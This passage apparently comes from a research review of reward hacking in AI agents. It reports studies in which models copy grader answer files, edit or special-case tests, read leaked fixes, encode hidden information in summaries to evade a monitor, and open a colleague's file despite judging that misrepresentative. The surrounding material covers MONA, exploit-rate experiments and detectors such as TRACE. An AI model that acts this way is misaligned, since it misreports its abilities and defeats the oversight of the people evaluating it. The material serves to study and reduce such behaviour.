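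In the remaining environment, the model summarised a loan application and then decided on it from the summary alone. Ordinary training taught it to use the summary's tone to carry hidden information that a monitor would otherwise have penalised, but MONA training did not.

### Horizons between one step and the whole task

Designers can choose a horizon between a single step and the whole episode by counting rewards over the next few steps and relying on the overseer's approval for what comes after. Farquhar and colleagues tried a range of such horizons in Camera Dropbox. They used value iteration, which calculates the best actions from a complete table of the grid's rules, so their results apply directly to planners that look only a short way ahead.

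Agents with longer horizons blocked the camera more often. When approval was accurate, a one-step horizon was enough for the task. When Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with large errors, some horizons were long enough to do the task well but too short for tampering. Without approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task, but it avoided tampering better than with very inaccurate approval.

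The range of safe horizons depended on how hard it was to tamper. In another version of the grid, the agent needed one, two or three boxes to block the camera, and the more boxes it needed, the further ahead it could look without learning to tamper. A larger grid, which lengthened both the task and the tampering plan, left the overall pattern much the same. To use this result, a designer would have to know the length of the shortest tampering plan. Farquhar and colleagues say designers won't know this in practice and should choose the horizon cautiously.

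MONA also depends on how the overseer decides what to approve. In the loan environment, Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval of each summary on the decision a second, fixed model made from it. The model being trained again learned to hide information in its summaries, because summaries that led to rewarded decisions now earned approval, which brought back the reward MONA was supposed to withhold.

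Heath replaced the accurate approval in Camera Dropbox with approval learned from examples. In the best run, the agent never tampered, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time. This run used 1,536 PPO steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. The agent had learned so little that the lack of tampering is almost no evidence about whether learned approval is safe.

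A short training horizon can also prevent an agent from learning good plans. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first thought was a mistake and later considered brilliant. An overseer who shared the experts' first impression would not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore don't recommend MONA for 2025 systems and present it as preparation for much more capable ones.

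### Exploits that fit in one step

Shortening the horizon does not prevent an exploit that is rewarded immediately. In the test-writing environment, the model could still write a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. Because this takes one step and is rewarded at once, MONA would reinforce it unless the reward or the overseer penalised it. MONA also leaves the agent with an incentive to make its next action look more useful to the overseer than it is.

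One of the agents in the apple-collecting world behaved this way. It received advice on how good each action was, again through movable blocks, and learned to choose the action with the highest immediate rating. Away from the blocks, it collected apples. When collecting an apple brought it next to a block, it picked up the block and carried it around, because this raised the rating at once. By contrast, the agent that learned from ordinary reward had crossed the room to reach the blocks.

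How much tampering a short horizon prevents depends on what counts as a step. Kumar and colleagues point out that an agent may choose among high-level instructions, each of which triggers a long series of smaller movements. A tampering plan that would take hundreds of movements could then be a single step. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making steps no larger than people can evaluate accurately.

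In the experiments where the model replaced the test function, it submitted the replacement in the same answer as its program and received the reward immediately. Each answer was already a single step, so a shorter horizon would not have prevented the tampering. Splitting the answer into smaller steps would help only if the overseer recognised the replacement as tampering and disapproved of it.

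## Varying the difficulty of the task and of the exploit

A trained agent may choose between an exploit and the honest solution by comparing how much work each would take. If so, its *exploit rate*, the share of runs in which it uses an exploit, should rise as the task gets longer and fall as the exploit gets harder. Several experiments on language-model agents test these predictions by varying the difficulty of either the task or the exploit while trying to keep the other unchanged.

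### Eight tool calls or two

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models computing jobs such as cleaning data, searching logs, speeding up programs and rebuilding damaged datasets. The agents could run commands and read and write files. A hidden grader checked their results, while a separate program searched the record of their commands for exploits, so a run could count as both correct and an exploit.

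In one job, the agent had to find every request in a 50-megabyte log that met certain conditions. The honest solution takes about eight tool calls, each of which runs a command or a piece of code. An agent based on OpenAI's o3 needed only two. It listed the files in its folder, noticed the grader's index, and copied the answers from it. When Thaman removed the index, the same agent searched the log.

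This exploit was easy to find as well as short. Listing the files is a normal way to start such a job, so the agent came across the index with almost no effort.

### Doubling the honest work

Thaman wrote a standard and a hard variant of each job. The median successful honest run took 12 tool calls on the standard variants and 23 on the hard ones, while the available exploits were meant to stay the same. Exploit rates rose for all 13 models, including these six:

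| Model | Standard variants (%) | Hard variants (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6 | 3.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9 | 8.2 |
| o3 | 11.8 | 19.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9 | 22.3 |

If each rate had been equally likely to rise or fall, the chance of all 13 rising would have been 1 in 8,192. The models aren't fully independent, since several come from the same developer and all faced the same jobs, but the pattern is unlikely to be chance. The figures for single models are much less certain, because each model attempted only ten instances from each of four families of jobs. The rise from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, isn't statistically significant.

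Besides being longer, the hard variants had two to ten times as much data, tighter limits on time and memory, stricter format rules, more hidden checks and more decoy files. An agent that runs out of time may use an exploit because it can't finish honestly, even if it never compares the two plans. Thaman elsewhere lists decoys among the material an agent could misuse, so the hard variants may also have offered more exploits.

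Thaman also linked jobs into chains of up to seven, in which each job used the results of the one before. Exploit rates rose moderately up to a length of four and then sharply at five. Thaman points out that the fifth job in every family is the first with a result the agent can't check for itself. Agents may turn to exploits when they can't tell whether honest work has succeeded, as well as when it takes longer. Longer chains also give an agent more chances to use an exploit, but that would produce a steady rise. The explanation based on unchecked results is tentative because there were only five chains of each length per model.

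Written reasoning might show directly whether agents compare the two plans. Among models that reveal their reasoning, 72% of exploits came with an explicit rationale. In Thaman's example, an agent calls reading an index more efficient than searching the raw logs. But according to the paper's appendix, its excerpts, including this one, are synthetic reconstructions of recurring patterns, so they can't show what any particular agent was comparing.

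### Blocking the exploits

Thaman tested the opposite change by leaving the jobs alone and strengthening the evaluator. Four measures together cut the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate barely moved, from 83.2% to 82.8%. Thaman also tried each measure separately:

- Protecting the grader's files and checking formats strictly cut the exploit rate to 3.8%.
- Removing files the agent didn't need cut it to 4.1%.
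- Verifying each step of the work cut it to 4.4%.
- Randomising intermediate results cut it to 5.2%.

If each measure had removed its share of exploits independently, about 1.3% would have remained. The actual figure was lower, which suggests that an agent blocked from one exploit sometimes switches to another unless the evaluator blocks that one too.

This fits the prediction, but it is weak evidence that agents weigh difficulty, because no agent can copy an index that is no longer there, however it makes its decisions. A better test would keep the exploit possible and gradually make it harder to find.

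The difficulty of the task and of the exploit also can't explain why models differ so much on the same jobs. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share an architecture and initial training on text. V3's later training relied mainly on imitating examples, whereas R1-Zero's used reinforcement learning. Their success rates were similar, at 77.8% and 81.2%, but their exploit rates were 0.6% and 13.9%. Reinforcement learning may have made R1-Zero more likely to find exploits, or more likely to use those it found. The two models' later training also differed in other ways, so Thaman treats the comparison as strong evidence of an association rather than proof of a cause.

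### Harder games with the answer on file

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on three games at five levels of difficulty. At harder levels, the agent had fewer guesses in the word game Wordle, more disks in the Tower of Hanoi, or a more thoroughly shuffled 15-Puzzle. The agent could also look through a simulated file system, which contained the solution and the game's source code with a deliberate bug. Looking at files didn't use up any turns.

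Exploit rates rose with difficulty for most models and games. Each combination of model, game and level had only ten runs, but the comparison is cleaner than Thaman's because the file system stayed the same throughout.

However, "difficulty" meant something different in each game. Moving *n* disks in the Tower of Hanoi takes 2^*n* − 1 moves, so going from three disks to seven lengthens the honest plan from 7 moves to 127. The bug lets a large disk sit on a smaller one, which cuts the 127 moves to 13. Reading the solution file saves the agent only the work of planning, because the file lists the same 127 moves.

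Taking away guesses in Wordle makes the honest plan less likely to work without making it longer. While searching the files for the secret word, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that "a direct deduction seems unlikely with only one guess remaining".

A simple model shows why this matters. Suppose the agent gives the honest plan a probability *p*ₕ of succeeding at a cost of *c*ₕ, and the exploit a probability *p*ₑ at a cost of *c*ₑ, with costs measured in units of the reward. If nothing else matters to the agent, it uses the exploit when

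$$p_e-c_e>p_h-c_h.$$

Extra disks raise *c*ₕ, and fewer guesses lower *p*ₕ. Both changes favour the exploit, so agents that exploit more often on harder tasks may be responding to a lower chance of success rather than trying to save effort.

### Hiding the answer

Roth and colleagues then made the solution file for Wordle harder to reach, in six stages. In the first stage, the instructions gave the file's location. In the second, the file was in the agent's home folder, and the agent had to list the files to see it. The researchers then moved it one folder down, then two, surrounded it with more decoys, and finally encrypted it and put the key in a separate folder. Each model played 30 times at each stage.

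For three of the models, the average exploit rate fell steadily as the file became harder to reach, as we would expect if they compared the effort of the exploit with that of the task. The other two, Qwen 3.6 and Kimi K2.5, used the file in every run when the instructions gave its location, but never in the five later stages. Each had 150 runs in those stages, so its average exploit rate across them was probably below about 2%.

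A difference in effort doesn't explain this drop well, because the second stage required only one extra command. Perhaps the two models never considered looking for the file. In that case, they were limited by the range of actions they considered, and the length of the search made little difference. Or they may have treated the mention of the file as permission to read it, much as Vaid's agents seemed to treat a note about accepted code as permission to cheat. An experiment that gave the file's location but forbade reading it could help separate these explanations.

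In another experiment, agents played ten games of Wordle in a row and remembered the earlier ones. The three models that used exploits often played several games before first using one, but after that they almost always did so again. We would expect this pattern if the difficulty of finding the file had delayed the first exploit, because an agent has to search for the file only once and can then repeat the exploit with almost no effort. But the agents had also lost some games before their first exploit, and losing might have prompted them to cheat.

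### Whether failure itself prompts cheating

In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) observed agents working on 20 problems from large software projects. The agents usually began honestly and searched for a leaked fix when they got stuck, first in the project's history and then across the whole disk. Gui had removed every leak, so these searches could not succeed. Attempts to find a leak were rare on easy problems, and more models tended to make them on harder ones. Gui estimated difficulty from how much an agent's results differed between runs, rather than varying it, and each model had only three runs per problem.

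This behaviour is consistent with the agent comparing the two plans, because each failure gives it a reason to lower its estimate of *p*ₕ. It is also consistent with a cruder rule of cheating after enough failures, whatever the prospects.

Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad*, tried to isolate the effect of failure by comparing models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text, on short stories about everyday tasks going well or badly. The models wrote the 1,774 stories themselves, and none involved cheating. The researchers called the average difference in activations between the two kinds of story "task badness". This measure rose when they told a model that its fix had failed more times, levelling off at about ten failures. It didn't rise when they told the model that the tests had taken longer to run.

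They then gave Qwen3.6-27B software repairs with contradictory tests, which no honest fix could pass. Task badness rose over the ten turns before the model first edited the tests, and hardly changed in runs without cheating. On a repair where Qwen cheated in 97% of runs, subtracting task badness from its activations reduced the rate to 39%. On another repair, adding it raised the rate from 41% to 87%.

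Neither change made the honest fix more possible or the test file harder to edit. Qwen still identified the tests as impossible to pass, but with less task badness it kept trying honest fixes for longer. Subtracting a separate pattern associated with impossible tasks reduced cheating only to 80%. Something about repeated failure therefore seems to encourage Qwen to cheat, beyond the effect of its estimate of its chances.

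The evidence is weaker for other models. In GPT-OSS-20B, task badness was about as high in honest failures as in runs that ended in cheating. Subtracting one of two random patterns also reduced cheating more than subtracting task badness. Even in Qwen, the artificial changes in task badness were about ten times larger than the natural rise, so normal changes probably explain only part of its cheating.

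Agents can also turn to an exploit without a long series of failures. *CheatBench* (2026) contains ten categories of tasks with planted opportunities to cheat. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues tested Gemma-4-31B on the CheatBench office tasks, where a reviewer rejects every report the agent writes and a competitor's report is available to copy. Most of the agents that cheated opened the competitor's report after no more than one rejection, and changing task badness had no significant effect. The instructions didn't clearly forbid opening the report, so the agents may not have regarded it as cheating.

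Just telling agents that they have failed seems to have little effect on cheating. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave five models small programming tasks with one test that contradicted the instructions. They also told some agents that they had failed repeatedly or that they faced shutdown. Neither message had a statistically reliable effect on cheating. However, two Claude models never cheated and the other three cheated in 65% to 86% of episodes, so there was little room for pressure to change the results. Roth and colleagues also found that threatening agents with replacement if they lost had little effect, and two of the models they tested used exploits less often when threatened.

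The Alignment Forum post *why do models task game* describes a run in which the agent found an exploit long before using it. DeepSeek v4 Pro had to make a dashboard load faster without changing how it looked. By step 27 it had noticed that the automatic checks wouldn't detect a change in appearance, but it decided to preserve the appearance anyway. It rejected the exploit again at step 63, later threw away all its work and started over, and used the exploit at step 112, after writing that it had spent too much time on the task. Only 2 of 77 runs ended this way, but in this one, the order in which the agent found the exploit and the honest solution didn't decide which one it used.

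### When there is no honest way to score

Harder tasks may produce more exploits simply because agents can't score any other way. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) studied the extreme case by altering tests to contradict the task, so that any program that passes must break the instructions. They told agents not to edit the tests, and to stop and report the problem if a test was wrong.

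With one altered test per task, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of repairs to real software projects but on only 2.9% of short programming problems. Honest work could not pass in either case, so this can't explain the difference. The software repairs gave agents more tools and files to work with, and Zhong and colleagues suspect that models are more inclined to cheat when they have tools because much of their training took place in such settings.

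Agents also cheated less when they had another way to finish. Zhong and colleagues let them end a task by asking for human help, and on repairs with contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. Asking for help didn't earn a passing score, so needing to pass wasn't the only reason these agents cheated.

Instructions can matter even more than a way out of an impossible task. Ozer and Nti added a sentence saying that the specification takes priority over any test that contradicts it, and agents then cheated in none of the 280 episodes, even though the tests were still impossible to pass honestly and the cheats still worked. Many agents had probably been treating passing the tests as the user's top priority.

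These results make it hard to attribute Thaman's higher exploit rates entirely to a lack of honest options, since all of Thaman's jobs had honest solutions. But an agent with 15 minutes and a tight memory limit may fail to reach one. Thaman's comparison doesn't include success rates for the hard variants, so some of the increase could come from agents that had no realistic chance of finishing.

### Harder tasks with fewer exploits

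Zhong and colleagues made software repair tasks impossible by altering their tests. Contrary to their expectation, models were more likely to cheat when the original repair had been easier. The researchers suggest that an agent may have to understand a complicated project before it can cheat on it. If so, the exploit was also more difficult on the harder repairs.

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern. They trained models on an arithmetic puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target. A model could solve the puzzle, change the target to a number it could reach, or rewrite the test to accept anything. Of eight models trained directly with reinforcement learning, only two learned to use an exploit. Several more did so when they were first trained on about 15,600 solutions from another model, only 1.2% of which used an exploit.

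Khalifa and colleagues then tested three of the trained models on two sets of ordinary programming problems, HumanEval and the harder LeetCodeDataset. The table shows what share of the solutions that passed the visible tests did so by cheating.

| Model | HumanEval (%) | LeetCodeDataset (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 38 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 41 | 10 |
| Qwen3-8B | 17 | 10 |

This way of counting makes the result more surprising. Honest solutions should be rarer on harder problems, which by itself would raise the share of passing solutions that cheat. Suppose a model passed 62 HumanEval problems honestly and 38 by cheating. If it passed only half as many honestly on the harder set, its cheats would have to fall from 38 to about 5 to make up 14% of its passes.

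Khalifa and colleagues think successful cheating is harder on LeetCodeDataset, but they didn't test this. Most of the cheating involved writing the expected answers into the program, which seems about equally easy on both sets because each problem has at most three visible tests. The two sets may differ in other ways that matter, such as how closely they resemble the training puzzles.

Larger tasks can also make exploits either more or less common. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and the exploit rate fell from 70.7% with 100 rows of data to 47.9% with 100,000. More data can make a shortcut harder to notice, but it can also help an honest model learn. Thaman's hard variants also had more data, but exploits became more common in them. Both results are consistent with the idea that agents compare the effort each option takes, but they show that exploit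 rates are hard to predict from the difficulty of the task alone.

### How many of these exploits were tampering

Little of this evidence concerns reward tampering in the strict sense. In the games where Roth and colleagues varied the difficulty, none of the exploits interfered with the reward channel. Agents read a leaked solution or used a bug in the game, but the program that decided whether they had won ran as written. Gui's agents had read-only access, so they couldn't have altered a test.

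Thaman classes 19% of exploits as tampering, which would be about 1.2% of all runs with the ordinary evaluator. Faked intermediate results (31%) and leaked answers (24%) were more common. The 19% figure may be too high, because the detection program counts writing to any file in the task folder as attempted tampering, even if the file doesn't affect the score.

The experiments with impossible tests involved much more tampering. When Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated on repairs with contradictory tests, they edited the tests more than 79% of the time. GPT-5 and o3 edited tests less often and also wrote programs that recognised a test or gave different answers to the same question. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues' main results for Qwen are also about edited tests.

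In Countdown-Code, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model rewrote the test in nearly all of its exploits on the original puzzle, whereas a 3-billion-parameter version changed the target and did not change the test. On the ordinary programming problems, the exploits Khalifa and colleagues found were mainly gaming, in which models copied answers from the visible tests.

In both ImpossibleBench and Countdown-Code, agents could open and edit the test file from the start. They could tamper with almost no searching, so these experiments can't show how exploit rates would change if the reward channel were hard to find.

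## Whether more reasoning leads to more or fewer exploits

A more direct way to test the effect of limited compute is to vary how much the agent can reason while keeping the task and the exploit the same. Extra compute may help the agent find the exploit, but it may also help it find the intended solution or recognise that nobody wants it to use the exploit.

Suppose an agent uses an exploit only if it finds one, fails to solve the task honestly, and doesn't reject the exploit as unwanted. If these events are independent, its exploit rate is

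$$e=f\,(1-s)\,(1-w),$$

where *f* is its chance of finding the exploit, *s* its chance of solving the task honestly, and *w* its chance of rejecting the exploit. With *f* = 0.2, *s* = 0.3 and *w* = 0.1, the exploit rate is about 13%. Suppose more compute raises *f* to 0.8 and *s* to 0.6. The exploit rate rises to 29% if *w* stays the same, but falls to 10% if *w* rises to 0.7.

### The same leaked fix at different effort settings

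Many language models have an effort setting that affects how much they reason. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) varied this setting for eight models while keeping the tasks, prompts and surrounding software the same. In one of their benchmarks, SWE-Bench Pro, agents try to repair real software projects. In the benchmark's original version, a project's stored history could contain the fix.

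OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol read the leaked fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high effort. These percentages are consistent with a set of 44 tasks, which would mean 7 tasks at low effort and 33 at extra-high.

The model also made more calls at higher effort, averaging 14.7 at low and 28.4 at extra-high on tasks it solved at every level. If every call had the same chance of leading to the fix, the additional calls would have raised the rate from 15.9% to only about 28%. The model therefore seems to have been more likely to look for the fix on any given call, although its runs may have lengthened more on harder tasks.

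Sun and colleagues then removed the project histories and blocked most internet access. GPT-5.6-sol still tried to look up answers online on 9.1% of tasks at low effort and 68.2% at extra-high, but the restrictions stopped these attempts. Without the leaks, its success rate at extra-high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. All eight models solved fewer tasks at their highest setting without the leaks, and the drop was statistically significant for five of them. Some of the apparent benefit of extra reasoning had probably come from copying.

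This is close to a clean test, and the difference is large. But each task ran only once per setting, and the detailed rates cover only one model. The exploit was a leaked answer, so the result doesn't show that more reasoning leads to tampering. It mainly concerns *f*, the chance of finding the exploit. *CheatBench* points out that retrieving a published solution can be reasonable for an ordinary software request, so the model may have seen no reason to reject it.

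An effort setting is also an imperfect measure of compute. In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026), two models wrote almost the same amount of reasoning about arithmetic problems at low and high effort, which suggests that the setting works more like an upper limit. However, GPT-5.6-sol did use more compute in the SWE-Bench Pro experiment, where its average cost on tasks it solved at every effort level rose from $0.27 to $1.24.

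### Exploits that need little searching

When an exploit is in plain view, extra reasoning affects whether the agent decides to use it more than whether the agent finds it. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested models in eight settings, and in most of them the exploit was in plain view. In one, a multiple-choice question came with a note showing which wrong answer would score highest. In another, a sales agent could reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. In a third, a customer-service agent could avoid bad ratings by withholding the feedback link from angry customers.

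The study compared six models at low and high reasoning effort, which for three of the models meant 2,480 and 16,000 reasoning tokens. All six had a higher average exploit rate at high effort, but the error bars overlapped for three of them. Every model also had at least one setting in which more reasoning reduced its exploit rate. In the sales setting, Claude models recorded fewer invalid sales when they reasoned more, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recorded more.

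The two Claude models could also answer without reasoning, and their average exploit rates were then at least as high as at either effort level. Perhaps a little reasoning was enough for them to notice that the exploit was wrong, while more reasoning gave them time to work out how to score well. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, but it does show that more reasoning can either raise or lower the exploit rate.

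Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. In each pair, the later model's exploit rate was 32% to 170% higher in relative terms. Thaman found a difference in the same direction between two DeepSeek models. However, this training can reward exploits as well as teach reasoning. Some of the earlier models also struggled to make any progress in the more complicated settings, so they couldn't have carried out the exploit even if they had tried.

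The OLMo pair showed the smallest increase. Its earlier model had already learned to write out its reasoning by imitating other models, which could explain the small increase if reasoning itself encourages exploits. But two of the models it imitated had been trained with reinforcement learning, so it may also have learned exploits from them.

In 2025, Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research used chess to study specification gaming by reasoning models. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues criticise that work for relying on a single toy setting. Results in chess can also depend heavily on the instructions. *CheatBench* describes a more recent chess test in which researchers asked agents to beat the best chess algorithms. Cheating fell sharply when the researchers instead asked agents to show their ability against other players. An agent told to beat the best algorithms may reasonably think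 it is allowed to use a chess program itself.

Reasoning can also affect how soon a model finds an exploit during training. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025), models that reasoned before answering learned to exploit a flawed reward sooner than models that answered directly, but both eventually exploited it almost as much as possible.

### How much reasoning a learned exploit needs

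A model can write several paragraphs of plausible reasoning and still take its answer from a leak. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, developed a method called TRACE (Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation) to detect this. It measures how much of the written reasoning a model needs before it can earn its reward:

1. Cut the reasoning off at several points, such as after 25%, 50% and 75% of its length.
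2. Make the model answer immediately at each point, and estimate the reward it can expect. For mathematics, Wang and colleagues averaged the reward over five answers.
3. Plot the expected reward against the share of the reasoning that the model was allowed to keep.
4. Calculate the area under the curve, which is the TRACE score.

If *R*(*t*) is the expected reward after a fraction *t* of the reasoning, the score is

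$$\text{TRACE}=\int_0^1 R(t)\,dt.$$

Suppose an honest response earns 0, 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 1 when its reasoning is cut off at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. The area under straight lines joining these points is about 0.28. A response that relies on a leaked answer might earn 0.8 with no reasoning and 1 at every later point, for an area of about 0.98. TRACE flags a response as an exploit if its area is larger than the average for the same model before reinforcement learning.

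Wang and colleagues tested the method mainly on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They planted four loopholes, all of which involved gaming rather than tampering:

| Task | Loophole in the prompt | Loophole in the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | The correct answer appeared as if it were a problem number | Any negative answer passed |
| Programming | The prompt included a solution and told the model not to use it | Any program containing the word "else" passed |

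To identify exploits independently of TRACE, they replaced the leaked answer with a wrong one or rechecked the response with the loophole closed. If the model could no longer succeed, they counted the original response as an exploit.

In tests, TRACE detected exploits better than a monitor, a separate language model that read the reasoning for signs of cheating. The comparison used the F1 score, which is high only if a method catches most exploits and raises few false alarms. For a 3-billion-parameter model trained with leaked answers, TRACE scored nearly 1.0 in mathematics and the monitor scored about 0.7. In programming, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the monitor scored below 0.1. TRACE also scored above 0.8 in mathematics when only about a quarter of the training problems contained a leak.

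Reasoning length didn't reveal the exploits, because it changed similarly in models trained with and without a loophole. In one example, a model calculated a wrong result and then switched to the leaked answer at the end, as if correcting itself. When Wang and colleagues made it answer early, it already gave the leaked answer.

So once a model had learned one of these exploits, it needed little reasoning to use it. Limiting its reasoning could therefore lead to more exploits. In the worked example, stopping both responses halfway would cut the honest response's expected reward from 1 to 0.2 but leave the exploit's at 1.

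TRACE can't show that exploits generally take less compute to find. Its score excludes the compute used to discover the exploit during training. Wang and colleagues also chose exploits that fit into a single answer. Tampering that required an agent to explore a computer and alter several files would be difficult to measure this way. A high score also doesn't always indicate an exploit, since a model may know the answer to an easy question before it starts to reason.

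Wang and colleagues also tested whether a model takes longer to find a harder exploit. They disguised the leaked answer as a calculation, for instance by writing 12 as 3 × 3 + 3. A 7-billion-parameter model learned to use the plain answer within a few training steps, but took longer as the calculation grew from one step to three. It still learned the exploit in every case, reaching nearly the maximum reward. The harder calculations also made the exploit easier for a large monitor to catch, because the model had to write the calculation out.

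### Programs that pass the visible tests

An agent's score can overstate its work even without an exploit. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 projects, ranging from a data parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately. Hidden tests checked whether the features worked together, as the instructions required. Zhao and colleagues call the difference between the two pass rates the "reward hacking gap".

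The gap was larger for larger programs. Its 90th percentile rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size, though the relationship was loose (R² = 0.21). More capable models had smaller gaps, because nearly all the models did well on the visible tests but the weaker ones failed more of the hidden ones.

Deliberate exploits were rare and don't explain most of this gap. On a database project, for example, agents often wrote separate code for joining tables and for grouping results, and the program failed when a query needed both. A compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision also had a gap of 14.5 points, mainly because it accepted invalid programs. These failures are closer to incomplete honest solutions than to exploits. The smaller gaps of capable models are therefore mostly evidence about *s*, the chance of solving the task honestly.

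The same is true of the failures that Chi, Li and colleagues (2026) found at low effort in *AI4AI-Bench*. They gave agents four hours to improve the code that trains an AI model, then ran the code and scored the result with an evaluator the agents couldn't access. Of 290 attempts, 19 were failed submissions that the evaluator couldn't score, such as an empty folder or a training run that didn't save a usable model. These made up 12 of the 80 attempts at the two lowest effort settings, but only 2 of the 110 at the two highest.

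Higher effort also improved the results. On a scale where the original code scores 0.1 and a perfect result scores 1, the average score rose from 0.094 at the lowest effort setting to 0.196 at the highest. The lowest setting was available only for GPT-5.6 models, but the average among those models alone also rose with each increase in effort. If more reasoning reduced exploits only by making honest work succeed more often, we would expect exploits to fall most on tasks like these, where low effort often fails.

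Extra effort doesn't always help, though. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.6-sol solved 76 of 89 command-line tasks on Terminal-Bench at high effort and 73 at extra-high. At extra-high effort, it solved five tasks it had failed at high effort but failed eight it had solved, a difference that could easily be chance.

### When the search continues past honest work

In one SpecBench run, extra search replaced a genuine solution with an exploit. The task was to write a C compiler, and a search program called AIDE repeatedly used the coding agent Codex to generate new versions. An early version was a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. A later version was a 2,900-line table of expected outputs for the visible test programs. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. AIDE chose the table because it had the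 higher visible score.

The agent had found a partial honest solution first, and with a smaller search budget it could have returned the real compiler. In the earlier example, by contrast, a small budget was enough to find only the tampering plan.

Across SpecBench, more search steps didn't reliably close the gap between visible and hidden results, and the largest gaps often widened. In an earlier paper, *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, Zhao and colleagues reported a stronger trend on Kernel-Bench, a set of tasks that involve speeding up small programs for graphics processors. They counted a result as reward hacking if a program ran faster on its own but didn't speed up the training of a full AI model. The gap between the success rates on these two measures grew from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100.

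As with SpecBench, these figures include more than exploits. A real speedup in a program run on its own can make no difference to a larger system. The trend may partly reflect agents running out of useful improvements early and then making changes that helped only the visible score.

According to *CheatBench*, Pan and colleagues found in 2022, before reasoning models, that stronger optimisation can raise the measured reward while reducing performance on the intended task. They found this across four domains.

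### Recognising and rejecting an exploit

The earlier paper also tested whether agents would exploit less if they spent some compute reviewing their own work. At certain points, the model checked its search history and judged whether it was exploiting the benchmark. If it judged that it was, later prompts included a warning saying so. Zhao and colleagues tried this on Kernel-Bench and on ALE-Bench, whose tasks involve scheduling, packing and similar problems. The table shows the percentage of results they counted as reward hacking.

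| When the model reviewed its work | Kernel-Bench | ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5 | 44.1 |
| After 10% of steps, at random | 81.6 | 39.8 |
| After 15% of steps, at random | 61.5 | 42.7 |
| After 20% of steps, at random | 79.9 | 53.6 |
| After a new best visible score | 59.1 | 64.8 |

Some of these differences may be chance, since it's hard to see why reviewing 15% of steps would help on Kernel-Bench when reviewing 10% or 20% did not. The most effective schedule on Kernel-Bench was the worst on ALE-Bench, although the ALE-Bench figures come from only ten problems. The reviews didn't change how the search scored its results, so it still selected the one with the highest visible score.

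Agents that choose how to use extra reasoning may not use it for this kind of review. Sun and colleagues found that agents checked their work more at higher effort, both when they succeeded and when they failed, but these checks were mostly about whether the work was correct. In one task, GLM-5.2 passed at lower effort. At maximum effort it did more checking but also rewrote the project's history, deleting a record it was supposed to preserve.

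*CheatBench* records when an agent comes across a planted clue to an exploit and whether the agent acts on it. Two older models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, found fewer clues than the newer GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and were less likely to cheat after finding one. These models differ in their training as well as in how much they reason, so the comparison can't show what extra compute would do to any one of them.

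An agent may use an exploit even when it recognises that the exploit is unwanted. In one *CheatBench* task, Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein so that a manager could assess the model's ability. After a checking tool rejected seven designs, the model searched the computer for a colleague's submission. According to a summary of its reasoning, the model thought that using the colleague's work would misrepresent its own abilities and that it shouldn't look at the file, yet it opened the file in its next action.
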